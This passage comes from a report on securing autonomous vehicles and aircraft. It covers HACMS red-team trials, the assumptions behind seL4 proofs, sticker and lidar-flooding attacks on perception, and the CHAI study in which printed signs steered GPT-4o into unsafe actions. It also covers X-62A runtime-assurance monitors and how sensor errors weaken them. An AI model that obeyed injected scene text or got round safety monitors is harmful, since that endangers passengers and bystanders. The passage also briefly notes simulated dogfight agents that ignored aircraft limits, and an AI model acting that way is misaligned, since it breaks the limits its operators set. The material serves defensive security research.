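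The other attack imitated a camera that had left the factory with malicious software. In one of its flight modes, the Little Bird circles whatever point its camera is pointed at. The altered camera software reported a point on a mountain just outside the geofence, and the geofence stopped the helicopter before it reached the boundary. Separating the components would not have been enough to stop this attack, because the camera was allowed to send such a point, so the engineers also needed a monitor that checked where the helicopter was going.

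DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, says that two test pilots were on board and that the programme was confident enough in the software to risk their lives. Rockwell Collins reports that the safety pilot could switch off or override the autonomous system at any time, which kept the flight safe whatever the new software did. The attacks were also prepared in advance, and Boeing itself wrote the one involving the camera. The flight showed that the defences worked in a real aircraft without changing how it flew. The six-week trials on the ground are better evidence of how hard the software was to break into, because the red team could try whatever it liked.

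### What the proofs covered

Fisher and colleagues report that, besides the proofs about seL4, the engineers proved that the quadcopter's software is free of memory errors, that it discards any message that is malformed or not authenticated, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. They also report proofs that the Little Bird's geofence software was correct.

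Rockwell Collins is more cautious about the memory errors. The claim depends on Ivory's compiler, the program that turns Ivory into C. In 2017 a proof that this compiler always produces safe C was still in progress, so the engineers relied on inspecting and testing the compiler. The quadcopter's software also contained about 2,500 automatic checks for faults such as dividing by zero. The engineers hoped to prove that these checks would never be triggered.

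*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that no single theorem covered a whole aircraft, so people still had to connect the kernel's proofs to the security of the complete system by informal argument. It lists the full set of proofs as up to date for one family of ARM processors, and the basic proof of correctness as up to date for a related ARM version that supports virtual machines. It does not list Intel processors, the kind used in the Little Bird's mission computer. The red team's trials are therefore more direct evidence about the version of the kernel that flew in the helicopter than the proofs are.

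### What the proofs assumed

Every proof assumed that the hardware was correct, so none covered attacks that exploit physical weaknesses in memory chips, for example by disturbing stored data electrically. *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) lists further gaps in the seL4 proofs at that date. The proofs modelled the memory hardware only in outline, did not cover the kernel's start-up code, and did not rule out timing channels, through which one component can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

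Such gaps can matter, as Fisher and colleagues show with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved it correct. A random test generator found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and in the description of the hardware, and the developers' proof relied on both being correct. Six processor-years of testing found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

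The specification can also be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a ground vehicle always brakes when an obstacle is within its stopping distance, which is v²/2a at speed v and deceleration a. If the specification assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second will start braking 22.5 metres from the obstacle. If wet ground limits its deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, it will hit the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 3 × 22.5), or about 9.5 metres per second. The software meets its specification but does not prevent the collision, so in the terms of the first section it passes verification but fails validation.

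The programme's proofs did not cover radio jamming. The quadcopter acts on valid commands that reach it, but nobody can prove that a command will get through when someone is jamming the signal. The engineers also assumed that the encryption was sound and that nobody could guess the keys. Most of the trials excluded attackers with physical access to the hardware, though a later trial included one such attack, the virus on the USB stick.

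A proof about software also cannot show that a sensor reading is true. If someone feeds the geofence a false position, it will keep the aircraft inside the wrong area. A Boeing simulation showed that one wrong value could make the Little Bird lose control. When the software wrongly concluded in mid-air that the helicopter was on the ground, it applied the weaker control settings meant for the ground. The next section covers attacks through cameras and lidar.

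Neural networks are even harder to cover with a proof because they have no written specification. Separation would help, since it would stop a hijacked network from altering the brake software. But the network could still fail to detect a person and send the brakes a wrong command that was properly formatted and authorised. To block such a command, the vehicle would need a monitor like the geofence, and the monitor would need a way to detect the person without relying on the network.

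### What "the red team found nothing" means

Fisher writes that the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any test after the first. DARPA says that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), credits the engineers with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end.

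Some weaknesses came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. The team got one of the aircraft to violate its geofence, and made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. There were also weaknesses in the radio communications, many aspects of which the programme had excluded early on. Engineers who were not experts in the new tools could also misunderstand what the tools guaranteed and build something insecure.

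Draper also mentions a "replay attack", in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again. The team discovered the attack by hand, and its checking program later found it in a model of the builders' code. A rule that the software must reject unauthenticated messages does not alone prevent this attack, because the repeated message is authentic.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if Fisher and DARPA are describing attempts to break in or escape from a partition, while Draper counts every way of making a vehicle do something it should not. Draper's count is more useful for an assurance case, because a helicopter that leaves its permitted area is a hazard even if nobody has broken into its software.

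The comparison over time is the strongest part of the evidence. The same team had found serious flaws in all of the original vehicles within six weeks, so its later failures to break in were not due to a lack of skill. It also knew the code, which most attackers would not. But the engineers had spent years fixing whatever this team found, and may have become better at stopping its methods than those of other attackers.

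How much a failed attack should reassure anyone depends on how likely the team was to succeed if there was something to find. Call this chance d. Suppose that an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a serious flaw exists and that none does. After the team finds nothing, the chance that there is a flaw becomes

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If the team would have found an existing flaw nine times out of ten, its failure to find one lowers the chance that a flaw remains from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it would have found one only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 41 per cent. The first trial suggests that the team was likely to find ordinary flaws, which the original vehicles had in abundance. Its chance of finding the subtle flaws that might survive a rebuild is unknown, and it had no chance of finding attacks that the rules excluded.

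The same reasoning applies to a 2021 test in which the programme's engineers invited anyone at the hacking conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded and calls the software "unhackable". But conference visitors have much less time than a professional team with six weeks, and some may hardly have tried.

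An assurance case can therefore use a red team's result to support a narrow claim, such as "In six weeks, with the source code and control of the camera partition, this team could not reach the flight controls." The claim should also name the version of the system that the team attacked and what the rules excluded, so that a reader can examine and challenge it. A claim that the helicopter is secure would need much more support, including reasons to think that the proofs' assumptions hold where it will fly.

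### Newer uses, and the effect of AI

DARPA says it has since applied the programme's methods to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the US Air Force would apply tools based on formal methods to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone.

Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins, has demonstrated a drone's autonomy software running in a virtual machine on seL4, using a real onboard computer connected to a simulated aircraft. The quadcopter's camera software also ran in a virtual machine, but autonomy software is more important because it decides what the drone does next. The kernel can keep it from tampering with other software on the computer, but the drone has to act on its output, so the safety of the whole system depends much more on what checks that output.

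AI tools that search code for flaws raise d for the red team, so a six-week trial that finds nothing is more reassuring. But attackers can use such tools too, and they can keep searching after the trial ends. A result from 2017 shows what skilled people could not find in six weeks with the tools of that time. It is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could find now by running an automated search day and night on a stolen copy of the code. An assurance case that relies on such a result therefore needs a date for repeating the trial and a record of the tools the team used.

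If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, even a better search will not find a counterexample. AI systems can now write proofs too, which could lower the cost that forced Boeing to leave so much of the Little Bird's code unverified. A separate, much simpler program checks every step, so it matters little whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Developers could also have a proof redone after each software update, when earlier test results no longer fully apply.

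The checking program cannot verify that the specification describes what people want, or that the real hardware and sensors behave as the proof assumes. Draper's team and the compiler tests still found faults in these areas. As proofs become easier to produce, red teams will have more reason to spend their six weeks there, for example by trying to steer an aircraft out of its geofence without breaking into anything.

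## Attacks on sensors and image recognition

Cameras and lidars respond to whatever light reaches them, so an attacker can cause a wrong decision by changing the scene, without breaking into any software. The proofs described in the previous section do not protect against this. An attacker might alter a road sign, project a picture onto a wall or shine a laser into a lidar. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack using a dotted sticker on the camera lens.

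### The stop-sign experiment

The first adversarial examples were digital images with changes too small for a person to notice. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make a neural network misclassify a real stop sign by putting stickers on it. They trained the network to classify 17 common American road signs, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. With full access to the network, they searched by computer for a pattern that would make it classify the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign from many distances and angles. They confined the pattern to small patches so that people would take it for graffiti.

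The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. One set of black and white stickers made the network classify it as a speed-limit sign in all 15 photographs, and another set did so in 10. The researchers then filmed the sign with the first set of stickers, using a phone mounted on a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled.

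The phone did not control the car, and the researchers cropped every image by hand to show only the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the share of answers that were speed limits fell to 70 per cent on average, although 90 per cent of all answers were still wrong. A real car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that detectors of the time still recognised such signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled one of them, YOLO. When DARPA (2019) announced a research programme on such attacks, it described the stop-sign network as one "used by a self-driving car", but the experiment did not involve one.

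### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 to see how widely such results apply. The paper, presented at the NDSS computer security conference in 2025, does not identify the four models but lists five candidates, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai.

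The researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, one of them by Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns against two publicly available networks, hoping they would also work on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs and one both, which gave 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign. They tried each combination three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

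Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7 per cent) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent on networks the attacker had not seen. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car and worked in all three runs.

Three runs are too few to rule out the other 28 attacks, because an attack that works 60 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. The researchers kept the number of runs low because the light would have changed during a longer session.

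### Why a hidden sign is harder than a false one

Three of the four cars stored the signs they detected. When the researchers showed one of these cars a sign for one second, removed it, waited a minute and then drove past the spot, the car still treated the sign as present. Because such a car stores a sign after a single detection, a false sign has to fool it only once, but an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach.

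Wang and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack succeeds with probability x in each period, independently of the others, its overall chance of success is

x^m for hiding a real sign, and

1 − (1 − x)^m for adding a false one.

If x is 50 per cent and there are five periods, the chances are about 3 per cent and 97 per cent. The researchers also applied a version of the formula to attacks whose designers had full access to the network. The method by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but in only 10 per cent at distances of 5 to 10 metres. Its estimated success rate against a car with a memory was 6.6 per cent.

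The independence assumption probably makes hiding look harder than it is, because an attack that works in one period is likely to work in the next. Memory cannot explain all of the failures, because the car without a memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that missed the stop sign had a memory. Differences between the cars' recognition networks must matter too.

The formula suggests that false signs deserve more attention, including projected ones, which an attacker can switch off after a second. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

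### Missing and false lidar returns

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can therefore send false echoes that make the lidar detect an object that is not there, or send so many pulses that they drown out the real echoes.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) reports tests of both attacks using a roadside device that could follow a moving car's lidar from 110 metres away. Earlier tests on moving vehicles had reached only 5 km/h. In the main experiment, a car with a roof-mounted lidar drove at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. At 60 km/h, flooding hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time when the car was between 70 and 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs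 about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair and reject echoes with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced this to stop lidars interfering with each other, but it also helps against attackers. In the laboratory, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from two such lidars, but an adapted attack removed at least 96 per cent. On the road at 60 km/h, the adapted attack always hid a pedestrian beyond 40 metres. Its success rate fell to 50 per cent between 20 and 30 metres, but at that range the software detected the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time even without an attack. The close-range figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack works.

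Self-driving software controlled the vehicle only in a separate, slower test, which used a small experimental vehicle with an older lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. When the researchers flooded the lidar, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. None of the experiments combined high speed, a newer lidar and software in control of the vehicle, so the evidence for a serious crash at speed comes from combining separate results.

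False returns can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, which would defeat a geofence like the Little Bird's. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching successive lidar scans. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disrupted this matching even in cities, where a scan contains many landmarks. Their defence checks the result against inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion without relying on outside light.

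Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern, so Sato and colleagues expect that software could detect it and slow the car. But detecting the attack does not reveal the missing pedestrian. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the measured points become almost pure noise, from which software cannot recover the scene. The paper therefore uses the full signal that the sensor records before reducing it to points.

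Another approach is to reject false pulses inside the sensor. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar chip that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73 per cent of measurements survived an attack, compared with none without the defence. The researchers tested the principle indoors and applied the strength check to recorded data afterwards. They tried only ordinary flooding, not the adapted attack.

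### Written instructions in the scene

Some developers want vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to help vehicles handle situations their training did not cover. Because these models can read signs, an attacker can try to use signs to give them instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for wording and colours that would make a model choose the wrong action, then tested the signs on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. Each cell in the table shows how often the model chose the attacker's action, first without the sign and then with it.

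| Task and the attacker's aim | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone makes an emergency landing on a crowded roof | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Car takes an unsafe action, such as driving on when it should brake | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone looking for a police car picks a civilian one | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Small robot car drives on towards an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
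| The same, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

For the first three tasks, the researchers tested the signs on images they had not used to design them. The robot-car tests used printed signs and pictures from the robot's own camera. InternVL2.5 often chose the wrong action even without a sign, so its lower figures do not mean it is safer.

In one robot-car test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward" and told the car to proceed. The model had recognised the obstacle, so better tracking or a memory of objects would not have prevented this.

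The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the developer's instructions to the model. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards, and the results do not show how newer ones would respond.

A developer could filter out all text or accept only authenticated instructions, but on a public street the vehicle would then also ignore a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to assess whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. Runtime assurance could also help. A simple monitor that stopped the robot whenever a separate distance sensor detected something in its path would have overridden the command to proceed, so the attacker would have had to spoof that sensor too.

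### Comparing models, moving sensors and whole vehicles

The next table compares results from the three kinds of attack. The measures and equipment differ, so the figures show broad patterns only.

| Attack | Recognition software, no motion | In motion | Whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | 100% of 15 photographs | 84.8% of frames, up to 20 mph | 2 of 12 combinations, 5 mph |
| Flooded lidar | Parked car hidden 98% of the time for 15 seconds | Pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time, 70 to 20 metres away, 60 km/h | Vehicle hit an inflatable car, up to 5 km/h |
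| Written sign, drone landing | 71.4% of new images (GPT-4o) | 92% of simulated flights | – |

Motion reduced the attacks' success less than one might expect. In the lidar experiments, the success rate did not fall as the car went faster. For stop signs, it fell sharply when researchers moved from a network they had built themselves to commercial systems they could not inspect, which also combine many frames before displaying a sign.

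The experimental vehicle in the lidar test had less protection because its detection software used only lidar. Many self-driving cars use sensor fusion, which combines readings from different kinds of sensor, so a camera or radar might still detect an object that the lidar has missed. Sato and colleagues consider fusion helpful but not sufficient, partly because researchers have found attacks on those sensors too. The benefit also depends on how the software resolves disagreements between sensors. A camera adds little if the software always uses the lidar reading when the two conflict.

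A vehicle can also use a map to locate stop signs. A taxi with a detailed map of its streets might stop at a junction even if its cameras missed the sign. The stop signs on the parking roof were temporary, so no map could have included them.

### Decoys, camouflage and military research

In war, decoys are like false road signs, and camouflage is like hiding a real one. An enemy has more freedom than someone putting stickers on a stop sign because it controls how its own vehicles look. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* reports that low-tech tricks can make targeting systems classify enemy vehicles as friendly, or friendly vehicles as enemy.

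The formula for road signs shows a trade-off in designing such a weapon. Suppose a decoy fools the recognition software half the time, and the weapon takes five independent looks. If one positive look is enough to select a target, the decoy succeeds 97 per cent of the time. If all five must be positive, that falls to 3 per cent. But the stricter rule also raises the success rate of camouflage that works half the time from 3 to 97 per cent, because one missed detection is enough to protect a real target. Using different kinds of sensor can help with both problems, since paint that confuses a camera may not hide the heat of an engine.

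DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019, because existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. It has published tools that let researchers test their own defences. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed for repeatable trials of defences against known attacks, and a software library of attacks and defences that originated outside the programme. GARD also used a public collection of images of real printed patterns, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that, by March 2024, DARPA had passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Outsiders can use these tools to check whether a defence works on a research model, but not how a weapon would perform in the field.

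A second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to fill that gap. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a red team and have it attack autonomous ground and air systems in realistic exercises. The test systems are a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The red team must consider several sensors at once. The experiments on road signs suggest that an attacker's knowledge of a system matters a great deal, and DARPA will measure how much it matters by giving the red team different amounts of information about the test systems.

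DARPA's *SABER* programme page says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield systems using AI "remain largely unknown". Proposals were due in May 2025, so a 24-month programme would run until at least the middle of 2027. Even then, the most useful figures may stay secret, because an enemy could use the success rates against a particular weapon to choose an attack.

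## The X-62A: flight-testing a fighter jet flown by AI

Engineers have tried safeguards similar to the Little Bird's geofence on the X-62A, a fighter jet that AI can fly. The jet, also known as VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. Since an upgrade, they also accept commands from an AI agent that reads the aircraft's state and chooses its manoeuvres.

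DARPA used the jet for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to build trust in AI for air combat. ACE started with the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. Human pilots have to master dogfighting before they move on to more complicated missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). Dogfighting is also dangerous. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, cited dozens of mid-air collisions among American F-16s and F/A-18s over a few decades.

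### From the simulator to a crewed opponent

In 2020, eight research teams entered agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s. The winning agent then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the simulation. But Defense News (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. An agent rewarded only for winning is not penalized for overstressing a simulated wing, so the 5–0 result was weak evidence of how it would fly a real jet.

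The testers then moved towards a real dogfight in stages, each of which added a danger that the one before had left out.

| Stage | Opponent | What could newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated aircraft | Nothing physical |
| Ground tests with real aircraft hardware | Simulated aircraft | The software might not work properly with the jet's own equipment |
| Flights from December 2022 | Computer-generated aircraft | The agent could overstress the jet or leave its airspace |
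| September 2023, defensive manoeuvres | Crewed F-16 | The two jets could collide |
| September 2023, offensive and then nose-to-nose manoeuvres | Crewed F-16, as close as 2,000 feet | There was less time to stop a mistake |

The first flights took place on 1–16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12, shared between ACE and a second programme that practised longer-range combat. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for another planned flight test, explains the advantage of a simulated opponent or partner. Testers can check the software before risking a collision between two real aircraft, and they pay for only one flight.

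By September 2023, the X-62A had made 21 flights for ACE and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force statement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 flights came before the dogfights, but the Air Force and Defense News include the dogfights in the total. Officials would not say whether the AI or the human pilot won more often.

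The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights tested a series of different programs. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without an accident would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it causes accidents on fewer than about one flight in seven. The flights do support a more modest claim by Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE. He told Defense News that their purpose was to demonstrate that the Air Force could test such agents safely.

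### What the safety pilots could do

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights. They monitored its systems and switched between agents in flight to compare them. They could disengage the AI at any time but never had to.

The test pilots were watching for trouble during a short, planned exercise, a much better arrangement than Uber's lone operator on a familiar route. They still had very little time. The Air Force says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited until then to judge whether the agent would turn away would probably have been too late. The pilots' safety therefore depended heavily on limits the team had set before take-off.

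Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied agents, gives two of these limits. The exercise had to stop if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The X-62A also has what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a "safety trip system". An official there said its design let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

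### Finding and correcting bad habits

Pilots in practice dogfights follow training rules, such as minimum height and separation. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Valpiani defined trust in ACE as "compliance with these well-codified norms" and added that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team had not expected.

Engineers first looked for violations in simulation. Johns Hopkins APL had built the training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected each agent to the jet. The engineers added the structural limits that the AlphaDogfight agents had ignored, and rewarded or corrected the X-62A's agents during training. According to Valpiani, live dogfights began only after the agents were routinely safe in simulation. Shield AI also required its agents to win more than 90 per cent of the simulated fights they started with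 an advantage, and be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those they started on the defensive.

Pilots found at least one problem that this process had missed. During early flights, Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that the jet should slow its approach as it gets nearer. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately on later flights, but gives no figures. It describes its aim as "near-zero" safety violations.

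Training an agent to follow a rule makes violations less common but does not guarantee that it will follow the rule in new situations. The engineers were also retraining the software between flights, so the next version might not follow the rule as reliably. A rule that must hold every time therefore needs a safeguard outside the agent.

### Runtime assurance step by step

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes such a safeguard as a filter between the main controller and the machine. A simple version works like this:

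1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command. Engineers do not have to prove anything about how it chose the command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and calculates whether a trusted backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits.
3. If the backup would still have time to act later, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If this is the last moment at which the backup can succeed, the monitor switches control to it. The backup is a simple manoeuvre that engineers have been able to check thoroughly.

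F-16s already carry a system that works this way to protect human pilots. When it predicts the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, and software separation of the kind seL4 provides can enforce this.

Engineers write the switching rule as a safety function, h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft. The function is positive when the aircraft has a safety margin, and the monitor must keep h(x) ≥ 0. For a minimum altitude, h has to measure how much height above that floor would be left if the backup took over now. Current height alone is not enough, because a jet 50 feet above the floor in a steep dive cannot avoid dropping below it.

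### The last safe moment to pull up

Suppose that an agent is diving towards a floor of 10,000 feet, and that the backup is a pull-up with the wings level. Then

h(x) = A − F − vt − d

where A is the altitude, F the floor, v the rate of descent, t the time before the pull-up takes effect, and d the height lost during the pull-up itself.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give simplified equations of motion from which d can be calculated. With the wings level, the nose rises at a rate of (g/V)(N − cos θ), where V is the airspeed, g is gravity, θ is the angle between the nose and the horizon, and N is the load factor, meaning how many times their normal weight the pilots feel. The altitude changes at a rate of V sin θ. Dividing the second rate by the first, and adding up the change as the nose rises from a dive angle γ to level flight, gives

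d = (V²/g) × ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)]

A jet flying at 800 feet per second (about 545 miles per hour) in a 30-degree dive descends at 400 feet per second. It loses 400 feet in the one second allowed for the monitor to respond and the load to build up, then another 868 feet in a 4 g pull-up. With a floor of 10,000 feet, the lowest safe altitude for the switch is therefore 11,268 feet. If the jet is at 15,000 feet, h is 3,732 feet and the agent can keep diving for another 9.3 seconds. If the dive continued past that point, the jet would break through the floor 3.2 seconds later.

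| Situation | Lost before the pull-up | Lost in the pull-up | Altitude at which to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° dive, 1 second, 4 g | 400 ft | 868 ft | 11,268 ft |
| 60° dive, 1 second, 4 g | 693 ft | 3,064 ft | 13,757 ft |
| 30° dive, 2 seconds, 3 g | 800 ft | 1,289 ft | 12,089 ft |

Doubling the dive angle nearly triples the height needed to recover, so a warning at a fixed altitude would come too late for some dives and far too early for others. The calculation assumes that the jet keeps a constant speed and does not steepen its dive during the first second.

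### The flight tests of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues flew a more advanced version, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. They completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They used a human pilot as the untrusted controller and told the pilot to try to break the limits.

Their backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which avoids a boundary ahead as well as a floor or ceiling. Many times during the flight, a monitor of this kind has to simulate the backup from the jet's present state and find the smallest margin along the way, which is the value of h. Guardrails did not switch all at once when h reached zero. It mixed the two sets of commands:

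command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

When the jet is far from every limit, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. As the jet reaches a limit, h falls to zero and λ rises to one, giving the backup full control. The constant β determines how close to the limit the jet must be before the backup has much effect. Singletary and colleagues prove that h stays at or above zero if it starts there, provided that the jet behaves as their equations describe.

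In one test, the pilot tried to fly up through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then down through a floor of 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the jet between those altitudes without taking full control. In other tests, they turned the jet along an invisible boundary while the pilot repeatedly tried to roll towards the forbidden side.

The paper reports complete success, but its measurements show some small violations. The load was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, but it overshot by fractions of a g. The guardrails had limited the command correctly, but the real control surfaces and actuators responded in more complicated ways than the model did. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor and ceiling as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup.

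A less obvious problem was that the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model left out the airspeed equation because Guardrails did not control airspeed, and no safety function covered airspeed either. A monitor enforces only the limits its designers specify. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the pitch of the nose and the wing's angle to the airflow.

These flights are good evidence that a monitor can restrain a skilled person who is trying to defeat it, but weaker evidence that it can restrain an AI agent, which might fail in ways a pilot would not think of. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software. In an earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*,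 the Test Pilot School put a new outside agent on the real jet in April 2026 and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Kohler does not report how often the rules had to intervene.

### Sensor errors and needless interventions

The proof also holds only if x is correct. If the altimeter in the example reads 300 feet too high, the monitor will switch 300 feet too late and the jet will dip 300 feet below the floor, although the calculated h never becomes negative. If the delay is two seconds and the designers allowed for only one, the jet will go 400 feet too low.

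Designers can add a margin for such errors, but the monitor will then intervene earlier. With the longer delay and gentler pull-up in the last row of the table, it would interrupt the same dive 821 feet higher, about two seconds earlier. If the jet could respond as quickly as in the first row, those early interventions would all be needless. In a dogfight, losing control for two seconds could make the jet lose its position, and a crew that found the monitor too cautious might want to switch it off. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor. They could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limits, but they preferred to leave the pilot more control.

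### Why target identification is harder

A monitor can compare physical quantities such as altitude, load and distance with a limit, but whether an aircraft is hostile isn't a physical quantity. To enforce the rule "attack only enemy aircraft", an engineer could define h as the probability that a target is hostile minus 0.99. That probability would have to come from recognition software, which is the part that most needs checking. If the software wrongly put the probability above 0.99, h would be positive and the monitor would approve the shot. Written criteria can also fail, as when the Tornado met Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile.

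Some rules for weapons can still be written as equations. A monitor could block any shot that would enter a forbidden area or pass too close to a friendly aircraft whose position it has. The second check would depend on friendly aircraft reliably reporting their positions, which the Tornado's transponder failed to do.

The 2023 dogfights did not test identification, because they involved one opponent whose crew were cooperating in the exercise. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A work had not yet covered.

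Tests in April 2026 filled part of the first gap when an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Following a heat source to an aircraft is a useful ability, but it does not by itself allow an agent to identify whose aircraft it is.

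### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

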